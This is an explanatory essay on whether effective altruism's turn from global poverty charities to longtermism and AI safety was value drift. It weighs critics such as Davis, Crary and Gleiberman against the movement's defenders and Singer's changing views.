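# Effective altruism's shift from global poverty to the long-term future, and the charge of value drift

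## Effective altruism, longtermism and how the dispute arose

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible with the resources given to it, and the movement built around that project. It took shape between 2007 and 2011, mostly in Oxford and the United States. Its first members became known for giving away a tenth or more of their income, living modestly and supporting global poverty charities backed by strong evidence. This early style is called old-school effective altruism. Much of the movement's attention has since moved to the long-term future, above all to the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may pose to humanity. Critics and defenders disagree about whether this was value drift, meaning a change in the movement's aim, or only a change in its members' beliefs about how to achieve the same aim.

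### The drowning child

Most effective altruists trace their ideas to an essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, as Levov (2026) notes in *Getting Good*. Singer wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made destitute refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million. Donors of every kind had given about £65 million, while Britain alone had already sunk more than £275 million into the supersonic airliner Concorde. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued from such facts to a duty to give:

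1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
3. Distance makes no difference to this duty. A neighbour's child ten yards away and a stranger in Bengal ten thousand miles away have the same claim to help.
4. The number of other people who could help makes no difference either. A bystander who does nothing does not excuse the next one.
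5. People in rich countries can prevent such deaths by giving relief funds the money that they now spend on things they do not need, such as clothes that merely look smart.
6. They therefore ought to give that money away, and they do wrong if they keep it.

The example of the drowning child supports the second step. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter little compared with a death. Few people dispute this, but the principle behind it would require them to give far more than they usually do. On its strong reading, donors should keep giving until a further pound would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would prevent in Bengal. Singer also offered a weaker reading, on which people need give up only what has no moral significance, and held that even this version upsets the usual distinction between duty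 and charity. People are usually praised for giving to famine relief but not blamed for buying a new coat instead, whereas Singer's argument implies that buying the coat is wrong.

Singer argued that people can owe more than £5 each even if £5 from everyone would give the refugees enough, because not everyone gives it. Others, including the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, had warned that people will stop complying with a moral code that is too far beyond their capacities. Singer called that an empirical question, thought the danger remote, and added that what people find possible depends greatly on what those around them do. Levov balked at the third step on first hearing the story from Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, wondering why anyone should pay for a stranger halfway across the world.

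Singer also separated the duty to prevent as much suffering as one can from the more practical question of whether giving away a great deal of money is the best way to do it, which the essay discusses near its end. The principle in the second step is not limited to any particular cause, but Singer's main examples are people already in plain need, whom a passer-by or a donor can reach.

### The organisations

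Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, with $300,000 from former coworkers. Its researchers look for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, publish their findings and direct donations to a few of those programmes.

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with Bernadette Young, Ord's wife. Within a year, 64 people had joined, according to the organisation's *Our history*. Members take the 10% Pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective organisations. The pledge's wording has changed over the years. In *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, Giving What We Can reports that more than 11,000 people have now taken it and credits Singer's essay with inspiring Ord and MacAskill.

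80,000 Hours, which began in 2011, is named after the approximate number of hours in a career. Its staff research how people can use their working time, rather than their money, to address the world's most pressing problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism started as an umbrella charity for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and now supports the wider movement without directing it. It registered as a charity in 2011, although the writer David Edmonds gives the year as 2012 in a passage included in the forum post *David Edmonds's biography of Parfit is out*.

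The movement's name dates from the same period. In October 2011 MacAskill wrote to the 80,000 Hours team that they needed a term for someone who "pursues a high impact lifestyle", because nobody liked "do-gooder". More than a dozen people then tried out words such as "effective", "efficient" and "rational" in front of "altruism". MacAskill later explained that the team was just starting to realise the importance of good marketing (Quillette, *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, 2023).

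Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, got much of the work on AI safety started. It began in 2011, when Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were launching their foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell went on recommending proven global health charities to individual donors, while the joint venture, GiveWell Labs, could investigate any cause anywhere. The venture became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and took its present name in November 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explained that it now worked with many donors and that its mission was still to help others "as much as we can with the resources available to us". It has been independent of GiveWell, the best-known evaluator of poverty charities, since June 2017, but the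 two still share two board members, Tuna and Hassenfeld (GiveWell, 2017).

### From choosing charities to choosing causes

While GiveWell compares charities, GiveWell Labs set out to compare problems. This requires cause neutrality, which means choosing a problem to work on by how much good one can do there, without prior loyalty to any problem. For example, a cause-neutral donor who has lost a parent to cancer does not favour cancer research for that reason.

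Staff at Coefficient Giving (2025) judge a problem by its importance (how many individuals it affects and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already receives) and its tractability (how much further progress such money could bring). They give lead poisoning as an example. It kills around a million people a year, a toll similar to that of malaria or tuberculosis. Before 2024, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. Progress also looked feasible, because after Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found blood lead levels roughly 30% lower.

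None of these tests is specific to poverty or to people alive today. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. Longtermists extend Singer's point about distance in space to distance in time, so that a person's claim is no weaker because they will live three centuries from now. Because far more people may live in the future than live today, longtermists give great weight to existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined.

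Cause neutrality leads to that conclusion only if one also believes that future people count for enough and that someone can foresee and change what happens to them. A cause-neutral donor who doubts either claim can keep funding malaria nets. People can also work on AI without being longtermists, because someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade may want to prevent it for the sake of people already living.

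The longtermist turn is the movement's shift of attention, staff and part of its money towards the long-term future, mainly through work on AI and pandemics. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* called longtermism "a growing strain" of the movement, popular with an elite in technology and politics.

### Main events, 2007 to 2026

- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell.
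- 2009: Ord, MacAskill and Young launch Giving What We Can.
- 2011: GiveWell Labs and 80,000 Hours begin, and the movement gets its name.
- 2013: GiveWell Labs begins to look beyond global health, at scientific research and at catastrophes that could strike the whole world.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins to fund work on AI safety.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell. It also gives a reported $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.
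- 2022: Carrick Flynn, the movement's first candidate for political office, loses a Democratic primary in Oregon after a campaign about preventing pandemics. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and with it the reputation of its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor.
- 2025: In April, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announces that its staff will put their proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In November Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
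- 2026: In September US officials begin to attack the movement by name.

Effective altruists were interested in catastrophic risks from early on. GiveWell Labs took them up two years after the movement got its name and nine years before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public notice. But 80,000 Hours kept a broader focus in its career advice until 2025.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked outside companies, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. President Trump, whose administration fears falling behind China, dismissed the danger as "a hoax". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that the Trump adviser David Sacks had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial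 Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. They were a target because many people from the movement work on safety at the leading AI companies. Nolan and Forlini (2026) concluded in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit wider public worry about AI.

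In a memo that then circulated in the White House, an outside political adviser to Trump accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it names Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, among the movement's builders; Amodei denies being a member. "Foreigners over citizens" is a complaint about old-school effective altruism, and "future hypothetical people" is one about longtermism. The adviser seems to dislike both for the same reason, their refusal to put one's own people first, and does not accuse the movement of drifting from one to the other.

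Other critics attacked the movement's closeness to wealth. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism as a justification for oligarchy. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), wrote that the movement's circle of concern "increasingly ends at other effective altruists". The development economist Elizabeth Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, reminded effective altruists that they did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

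In October, *The Economist* called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea". It gave the subject its cover, a leader, a long report and space for a reply by MacAskill, as Puel (2026) describes in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*.

Singer picked up that phrase in a reply to the administration on 20 October, which Suzi Jamil (2026) posted as *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. Singer defended the movement's work on AI but led with poverty, citing $1.4 billion in donations to charities that GiveWell's researchers expect to save over 340,000 lives. The movement cannot take all the credit for that sum, since GiveWell counts more than 150,000 donors and Singer puts effective altruists in the tens of thousands. Singer wrote that the Oxford students who started the movement were only trying to answer "a simple question", but the reply contains two such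 questions. One, how to do the most good possible with the resources people have, leaves the choice of cause open. The other, "What is my responsibility to others?", is closer to the question of 1972.

Robinson, speaking for the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave an interview to the news agency AFP, which eNCA ran as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) on 9 November. Robinson said that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", because global health and development has received much more money for many years. Critics who look at attention can therefore disagree with defenders who look at funding about what the movement prioritises. Nobody has the authority to settle the matter, because effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, considers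 this a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

People hold three main positions on the longtermist turn. Some critics, including the early follower who wrote *The sad decline of effective altruism*, believe the movement began with a duty to the world's poorest people and abandoned it. Others believe global poverty was mostly the public face of a movement whose leading figures cared more about other things. A critic in The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* calls this public face "Normie EA". Defenders believe the movement was always committed to asking how to do the most good, and that its members followed the arguments where they led.

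## The case that the movement abandoned the global poor

Futrelle (2026) puts the drift charge briefly in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, writing that the movement began by trying to improve the moral logic of charity and turned into "something considerably stranger". *The sad decline of effective altruism* is a longer critique by a former admirer who was one of the first people to take the 10% Pledge and helped to run a university group in the mid-2010s. It accuses the movement of "largely dropping the focus on the global poor" and calls it "a betrayal" that people who once insisted on the equal value of every life now like to feel superior to outsiders.

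A sympathetic critic in Quillette concluded that the "bed-nets phase" of the movement "was its finest hour". The phrase came from Bankman-Fried, who had told a journalist that he never had such a phase. Some people still in the movement share the critics' nostalgia. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill reports meeting the view that effective altruists should go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

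### The argument

Put together, the critics' case runs as follows:

1. Effective altruists won people's trust and money by promising to help those who need it most, through charities that could show that their work succeeds.
2. Many of the movement's leading members and organisations now favour work on AI and the long-term future, where nobody can check in the same way whether a grant did any good.
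3. Money, talent and attention are limited, so the old causes lose what the new ones gain.
4. The global poor have the most urgent claim to help, and few other donors will make up their loss.
5. The movement has therefore broken its promise, at the expense of the world's poorest people.

The movement's early causes support much of the claim that it promised to help the global poor. MIT Technology Review lists mosquito nets, vitamin A and malaria medication among them, but also animal welfare in Asia, so the movement never worked only for poor people.

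The critic in Quillette writes that in 2023 nearly 700 million people lived on less than $2.15 a day, and that saving a life in the poorest countries cost about 180 times less than in the United States or Britain. Because effective altruists deliberately chose neglected problems, nobody else will take over the work if they leave it. The need has grown since then. In the October 2026 reply that Jamil posted, Singer cites research suggesting that American cuts to foreign aid have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths.

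The claim that AI safety takes money from the poor is weaker. A dollar spent on AI safety is lost to the poor only if the donor would otherwise have given it to them. Neither Bankman-Fried's money nor Elon Musk's was likely to go to malaria nets. Bankman-Fried thought that most donations should serve longtermist ends and regarded global health as a more emotional choice. Musk showed little interest when MacAskill met him at a conference in 2015 and brought up global poverty.

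The loss is easier to see in where people have gone. GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky now works on AI safety at Anthropic. MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, so students who might once have first heard about malaria charities now hear about AI instead. In Quillette in 2023, MacAskill responded to such worries by saying that most of the money in the wider movement still went to global health, and that many people working on AI, including MacAskill, still donated to it.

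### Three complaints

Critics often conflate three complaints that call for different remedies: that the movement neglects people alive today, that its giving has become less reliable, and that its members spend the money on themselves.

The charge that the movement neglected the global poor is a moral one. It would stand even if someone proved that AI safety grants are effective, because families without malaria nets would still lack them. The remedy for this neglect is to give more to the poor.

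GiveWell recommends charities that can demonstrate results, whereas Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if success would be valuable enough, an approach known as hits-based giving. The critic in Quillette worries that, with so few measures of success, nobody can hold the funders to account, and they can go on believing their work is supremely important when it may be a waste. Chugg, in *What we don't owe the future*, likewise complains that people who urge concern for the distant future offer nothing concrete. But donors can also gamble on behalf of the poor, for example by paying for a campaign to change a poor country's economic policy, so moving the money back to poverty would not by itself make its results reliable.

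The complaint about self-serving spending concerns who benefits, so it could also apply to a poverty charity whose staff spent donations on pleasant conferences. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Crooked Timber, 2024) is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm, but suspects that the interests of billionaires, and of researchers in need of jobs, have captured the movement's thinking. Williams (2026) makes a related charge about the movement's closeness to AI companies in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

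A critic can make this last complaint without caring much about the global poor. Scharpf, who accuses Silicon Valley of using effective altruism for "moral laundering", suggests that some of the brainpower now devoted to future generations could go to problems in "Silicon Valley's own backyard". Old-school effective altruists would object to favouring people because they live nearby.

### Davis on the movement's own tests

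Davis, writing in Jacobin, makes the fullest case that the movement now serves itself. Davis accepts that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, is a better place for money than many of its competitors, and thinks critics are wrong to attack the movement's basic pitch. Davis argues that the movement's founding principles, though not misguided, now rank third or fourth among its priorities, behind maintaining "a playground and safety net" for a well-off few in and around the technology industry.

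By Davis's count, more than half of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 went to long-term causes. Davis also judges AI safety by the movement's own tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Davis does not dispute that it is important, but says the problem looks intractable because nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe. It also hardly looks neglected, since Anthropic has just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Davis adds that some safety research has made AI more capable, including training on human feedback and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

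If AI safety fails these tests, something else must explain why it still attracts the money. Davis argues that it appeals to effective altruists because it lets them spread funds around their own circle, through a "dizzying number" of conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

The tests are less clear than Davis suggests. Anthropic's value reflects what investors expect to earn from AI, not what anyone spends on making it safe. The movement also counts a problem as tractable if more money would bring some progress, even without a full solution. And if AI safety did fail both tests, effective altruists might simply have misjudged it. Showing self-dealing would require more direct evidence, such as grants to insiders for work that outsiders could have done better. A commenter on *The sad decline of effective altruism* found that the largest grant in Coefficient Giving's main AI category funds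 a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Grant records like this are relevant evidence for the charge, though one grant settles little.

### Singer's warnings and Singer's defence

Singer has both criticized the longtermist turn and defended the movement. In 2016 he advised readers not to take AI researchers' estimates of the danger too seriously, because only 31% of those surveyed had replied and researchers had an incentive to exaggerate their field's importance. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* (2019) reports that three years later he said in an interview that the movement had "moved too far" and was putting too many resources into "rather speculative long-termism". He thought the chance of disaster was small, doubted that anyone yet knew how to prevent it, and expected a focus on malevolent AI to make effective altruism "a very narrow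 movement". He also thought there was time to consider the problem, since AI clever enough to take over was perhaps 50 to 100 years away.

The article used Singer's own views to answer these reasons. Singer had said elsewhere that a 1% risk of extinction would be worth acting on, and experts in one survey had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 18%. Even if that estimate were cut sharply to allow for bias, the risk would still be above Singer's threshold. The article also argued that if nobody knew how to prevent the disaster, that was a reason to pay for research. Singer could still raise the complaint about reliability, that an expert's guess is no basis for taking money from charities with proven results.

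Singer's warning in October 2021 went further. *The Hinge of History* (Singer, 2021) responded to Karnofsky's argument that humanity may begin to populate the galaxy this century and that choices made now could matter for billions of years. Singer granted that this might be true. But he cited *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an attack on the idea that Émile Torres, a former longtermist, had published in Current Affairs that July. Singer warned that people who look at the world in terms of existential risk can come to see its present problems as almost nothing, and can justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He compared this to how Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He did not suspect living longtermists of wanting atrocities, but he noted that Marx had not foreseen those crimes either.

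Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He argued that if this century is decisive, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve its outcome as almost anything else, and that this help is worth giving even if the century is not decisive.

Members of the movement's online forum raised two main objections. Some thought it very unlikely that fighting poverty reduces the risk of extinction as much as work aimed directly at that risk. Another said that the comparison with Marx would apply equally to Singer's own cause, because someone could have told the young Singer that concern for billions of farm animals might also one day excuse violence. The objection about poverty is strong, since Singer gave no evidence that schooling protects anyone from an engineered virus or a dangerous AI. The comparison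 with Marx supports a rule against doing terrible things for a distant goal, which people can follow whatever cause they choose, but it does not show that longtermism is false.

By October 2026 Singer was praising effective altruists for having been right about AI. In the reply that Jamil posted, he credits them with warnings that go back a decade, to about the time when he was telling people to discount such warnings, and cites recent break-ins by AI agents as confirmation. So Singer has changed his position on the danger of AI. But he doesn't mention trillions of future lives in the reply. He defends AI safety as a way to make AI go well for humanity, and places it alongside malaria nets and better conditions for animals. Someone can hold that view and still object, as Singer did in 2021, when longtermists use the size of the future to make present poverty look trivial.

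### Whether living people have the stronger claim

The complaint about neglect usually rests on the moral premise that people suffering now have a claim to help that merely possible future people lack. In *Towards Ineffective Altruism*, Triedman supports this premise by quoting the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations" or for a happiness that may never come. Popper held that all generations have "an equal right to be considered", but that people's immediate duties are to their own generation and the next.

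Much depends on this premise, as an example by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, which Triedman also quotes, makes clear. A donor called Shivani has $10,000. If the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for every $3,500, Shivani's gift will save about three people. Shivani could instead pay for work on a future world government, under these assumptions:

- There is a 1% chance that a world government will arise in the next century.
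- Grants of $1 billion would have a 0.1% chance of improving it until the end of civilisation.
- The improvement would raise the well-being in an average future life by 0.1%.
- A quadrillion people (10¹⁵) are still to come.

The expected benefit of the $1 billion is 10¹⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001, or ten million lives. Shivani's share of that is 100 lives, far more than malaria nets would save for the same money. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, instead of the quadrillion, reduces her share to less than a thousandth of a life.

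The premise is most plausible where the future people may never exist. If humanity dies out, the quadrillion will never be born, so none of them will suffer or have cause to complain, whereas a child with malaria already exists. The premise is less plausible for people who will exist whatever happens. Someone who buries poison that will kill a child in 2150 does wrong, even though that child has not been born.

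Longtermists reply that distance in time does not weaken a person's claim to help any more than distance in space does. A critic can accept this and still put the living first because donors know who they are and how to help them. Singer made this argument in a remark quoted in Oxford Political Review, saying that when distant outcomes are too uncertain, people have to rely on the nearer ones they can predict. But this argument concedes that future people matter just as much, so the complaint is no longer about morality but about evidence.

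A reader who works mainly on global health and animal welfare told Triedman that engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear weapons also threaten people alive today. At $3,500 a life, $1 billion spent on malaria nets would save about 286,000 people. To do as much for people now living, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about one in 28,000. Anyone who believes it would can favour AI safety for the sake of people alive today, including the poor. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a donor who insists on proven results will still choose the nets.

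### Critics who reject the original project

Davis and the critic in Quillette approve of effective altruism's original aims and complain that the movement has drifted from them. Other critics think it was wrong from the beginning. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary objects to the idea of doing "the most good". Effective altruists try to judge the world from no particular point of view and to rank actions by their results. Crary holds that no single ranking can capture what is right, because people can see what matters in a situation only through a trained moral sensitivity, and because acting rightly sometimes means giving people what they are owed rather than making them better off.

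Crary also draws on an older objection that the movement's methods favour simple actions with quick, measurable effects over political efforts to change the causes of misery. In 2019 the movement's main evaluator of animal charities recommended at least eight groups that focus on farm animals. Six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two put more weight on changing the system.

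Returning to funding malaria nets would not answer these objections. Even so, Crary (2024), in *Open to Debate*, followed three objections to the original project with a fourth, that the movement had lost its early focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering. These criticisms are consistent, since a bad project can become worse. But Crary cannot add, as Davis can, that effective altruists should live up to their founding principles. Crary does not put present people ahead of future people either, and *The toxic ideology of longtermism* calls longtermism a poor guide even to concern for people not yet born.

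Triedman rejects maximising itself and recommends an "ineffective altruism" that might include giving $10 to a homeless person who asks for it. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the whole movement "a dangerous cult".

These critics would still oppose effective altruism if all the money for AI safety went to malaria nets instead, whereas the critic in Quillette would probably be delighted. An early pledger, writing in *The sad decline of effective altruism*, still loves the old movement but thinks the present one is beyond repair and wants people who miss the old one to start something new.

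## The case that global poverty was only the public face

Other critics believe that effective altruism's leading members cared most about existential risk from the start, and talked about global poverty because it won trust and brought in recruits. If these critics are right, the leaders never changed their aim and only became more open about it.

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, makes the most detailed case that global poverty was only effective altruism's public face. When MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism, in 2022, many journalists wrote as if a poverty movement had suddenly become concerned with AI. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman argued that they had misunderstood the movement all along.

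### Gleiberman's study

Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part, and collected more than 12,000 texts. The study analyses 4,836 of these, most written between 2006 and 2022. About a quarter come from three forums: the movement's own EA Forum, LessWrong, where many members worry about AI, and Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians that went inactive in 2014. The rest include handbooks, grant databases, tax forms and podcasts from more than 233 organisations, and the personal sites of about 90 influential people. Gleiberman read them for recurring themes, used web archives to recover deleted pages, and traced money from funders to recipients.

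Gleiberman quoted what members had written to one another and interviewed nobody. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises members to consult it before they give interviews, so Gleiberman expected them to be more candid among themselves. Readers can check the quotations, but Gleiberman never asked the people quoted what they had meant.

Gleiberman distinguishes two versions of effective altruism. The public-facing version, found in popular books, talks and newspaper columns, is about giving to the global poor and, less prominently, ending factory farming. The core version, which leaders and committed members discuss among themselves, centres on existential risk and AI. Gleiberman traces it to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology. One name can cover both versions because of "strategic ambiguity", in which leaders use phrases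 so vague that each audience fills in its own meaning.

| Phrase | What newcomers understand | What committed members mean |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | A life counts equally wherever someone lives it | A life counts equally whenever someone lives it |
| Cause neutrality | Choose malaria nets over a charity with personal associations | Be ready to choose AI safety over malaria nets |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Estimates of expected value, which rest partly on subjective probabilities |
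| Doing good | Supporting charities that help the poorest people | Protecting the long-term future, often by supporting other effective altruists |

Because the words stay the same, a recruit can move in small steps from the newcomers' meaning to the committed members' meaning, and each step seems to follow from something the recruit already accepts. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge" and regards it as indoctrination.

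In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism published a model of recruitment that it called a funnel. People enter as an audience, some become followers, participants and contributors, and a few reach the core. A 2019 guide for local groups advised that getting "a few people all the way through the funnel" mattered more than moving everybody one stage further. The Centre defined the stages by how committed people are and did not mention causes. Gleiberman adds that poverty sits at the wide top and AI at the narrow bottom, a pattern the team behind the movement's own survey had also noticed in 2017.

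The founders' careers support Gleiberman's claim that their interest in existential risk came early. By 2004 Ord was writing papers with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make existential risk an academic subject. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create the new organization's first logo. Nick Beckstead co-founded Giving What We Can's first American chapter in 2010 and later co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. He was writing a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future when he told reporters about giving to the distant poor.

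### What leading members wrote

The closest thing to a written plan is an exchange on the forum Felicifia on 22 June 2011. A high-school student had noticed that High Impact Careers, soon to become 80,000 Hours, always talked about "lives saved". A user called "utilitymonster", who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was "exactly the right thing". The user said the group should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk), and direct resources to x-risk later if an excellent opportunity arose. Gleiberman believes the claim to leadership because MacAskill, Ord and others who used the forum under their own names never disputed it.

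Earlier in the exchange, utilitymonster had told the student that Giving What We Can, unlike the careers group, was "explicitly poverty-focused", and had guessed that 10% to 15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were heavily interested in existential risk. If that guess was right, the great majority of people who took the pledge were not heavily interested in it.

In a June 2012 discussion on Felicifia about donating to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill, who then used the surname Crouch, wrote that new effective altruists tend to begin with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". That November, again asking for donations, he wrote on LessWrong that, for anyone who takes those arguments seriously, "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". A reader who favoured research on existential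 risk had objected that most of the money his organisations raised went to poverty and animal charities. MacAskill answered that 34% of the 80,000 Hours members surveyed intended to give to work on existential risk. The survey covered only 26 members, and 61% of them planned to give to poverty charities.

These posts are hard to reconcile with what MacAskill said ten years later. In *What We Owe the Future* he wrote that he had tried to make the case for longtermism "that would have convinced me a decade ago", which suggests that he was not yet convinced in 2012. He may have found the arguments strong then without fully accepting them, but the public story of a slow conversion omits how favourably he was already describing them to donors.

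Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which focuses on the dangers of AI, was blunter. In 2013 a committed effective altruist posted *A critique of effective altruism* on LessWrong as an exercise in arguing against one's own beliefs. Yudkowsky commented that the parts of the movement unrelated to existential risk mattered "only insofar as they raise visibility" and drew more people into "the actual plot". In a 2015 Facebook thread, he argued that neither existential risk nor animals could be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was "immediately comprehensible as Good".

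Two more admissions date from 2018, when members were discussing a new edition of the movement's handbook in its public Facebook group. Jonas Vollmer, who helped lead the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, wrote that it prioritized the long-term future but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Vollmer did not say that any money given for the poor had gone elsewhere.

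Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was pleased to find that the core members cared most about the far future, but uneasy that their public materials gave a different impression. Kulveit compared this, "with some exaggeration", to "a conspiracy or a church", in which people first meet easy ideas such as malaria nets and discover very different ones as they become more involved.

### From ambiguity to fraud

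Gleiberman has no doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. But in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the movement a Trojan horse and claims that its founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members.

Most of Weiss-Blatt's evidence is quotations that Gleiberman had already collected, some of which appear in shorter form. For example, Techdirt prints utilitymonster's advice about the public face but omits the estimate that only 10% to 15% of members were heavily interested in existential risk. Weiss-Blatt does quote more of what Sam Hilton, a former organiser in the movement, wrote in 2020. Hilton had felt that a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours "had a hidden agenda to push me to work on AI". The complaint is first-hand, but it concerns one adviser and was written long after the movement's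 early years.

In a 2022 Salon article, *Selling “longtermism”*, Torres extends the charge to longtermism itself. MacAskill had compared two definitions of the word in a 2019 forum post. Under one, people should be most concerned about the long-term future, a view he thought "probably right". But he came to prefer the other, which required only particular concern for the future, because it would appeal to more of the public and more policymakers. Torres also suspects that MacAskill left vast future populations of digital people out of *What We Owe the Future* because they would sound bizarre, though MacAskill said he had run out of space.

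MacAskill's own explanation of his choice of definition is good evidence that a leader of the movement fitted his language to his audience. But it shows only that he asked the public to accept a milder longtermism than his own, and has no bearing on whether he cared about poverty. Torres even writes in Salon that the movement's "initial focus was on alleviating global poverty" and that a growing number of members moved on later, which is the charge of value drift. By 2026 Torres had also accused MacAskill and others of misleading the public about how modestly they lived. Even if that is true, they could still have wanted to save children from malaria.

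### What the quotations can show

Gleiberman prioritized texts by leaders and discussions of how to present the movement. This is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone thought of poverty as a recruiting tool, and some people clearly did. We can't tell how many, because Gleiberman does not count how many of the 4,836 texts support the thesis and how many contradict it. Yudkowsky's comment is the plainest, but he was not one of the four people who launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he was describing what he wanted from a movement that other people were running.

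Gleiberman also treats what members wrote on forums as their real opinion and what they told the public as a front. But forum posts are written for an audience too. On LessWrong in 2012, MacAskill was trying to raise money from readers who were unusually worried about AI, so he had as much reason to emphasise existential risk there as to emphasise malaria in a newspaper. Someone who cared about both causes might also have emphasised a different one to each audience.

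Effective altruists also did little to hide their interest in existential risk. Gleiberman could read all three forums without an account. Scott Alexander, an influential blogger who supports work on AI risk, said on a popular public blog in 2015 that its supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public-facing spaces. In 2012, 80,000 Hours published an interview about existential risk research at Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky told GiveWell's board in January 2013 that he had never believed evidence was the only path to doing the most good, and GiveWell put the recording on its website. Even Singer's popular introduction to the movement, *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), ends with a chapter on extinction, although Singer presented the subject as the far end of a philosophical conversation.

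Gleiberman answers that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and this argument has some merit. A person who read MacAskill's newspaper columns and gave to a malaria charity had no reason to search a utilitarian forum for his other priorities. Leaders can mislead people through what they emphasise, even if they keep nothing secret. The public posts are therefore strong evidence against Weiss-Blatt's claim of a plot, but much weaker evidence against the claim that leaders left a convenient misunderstanding uncorrected.

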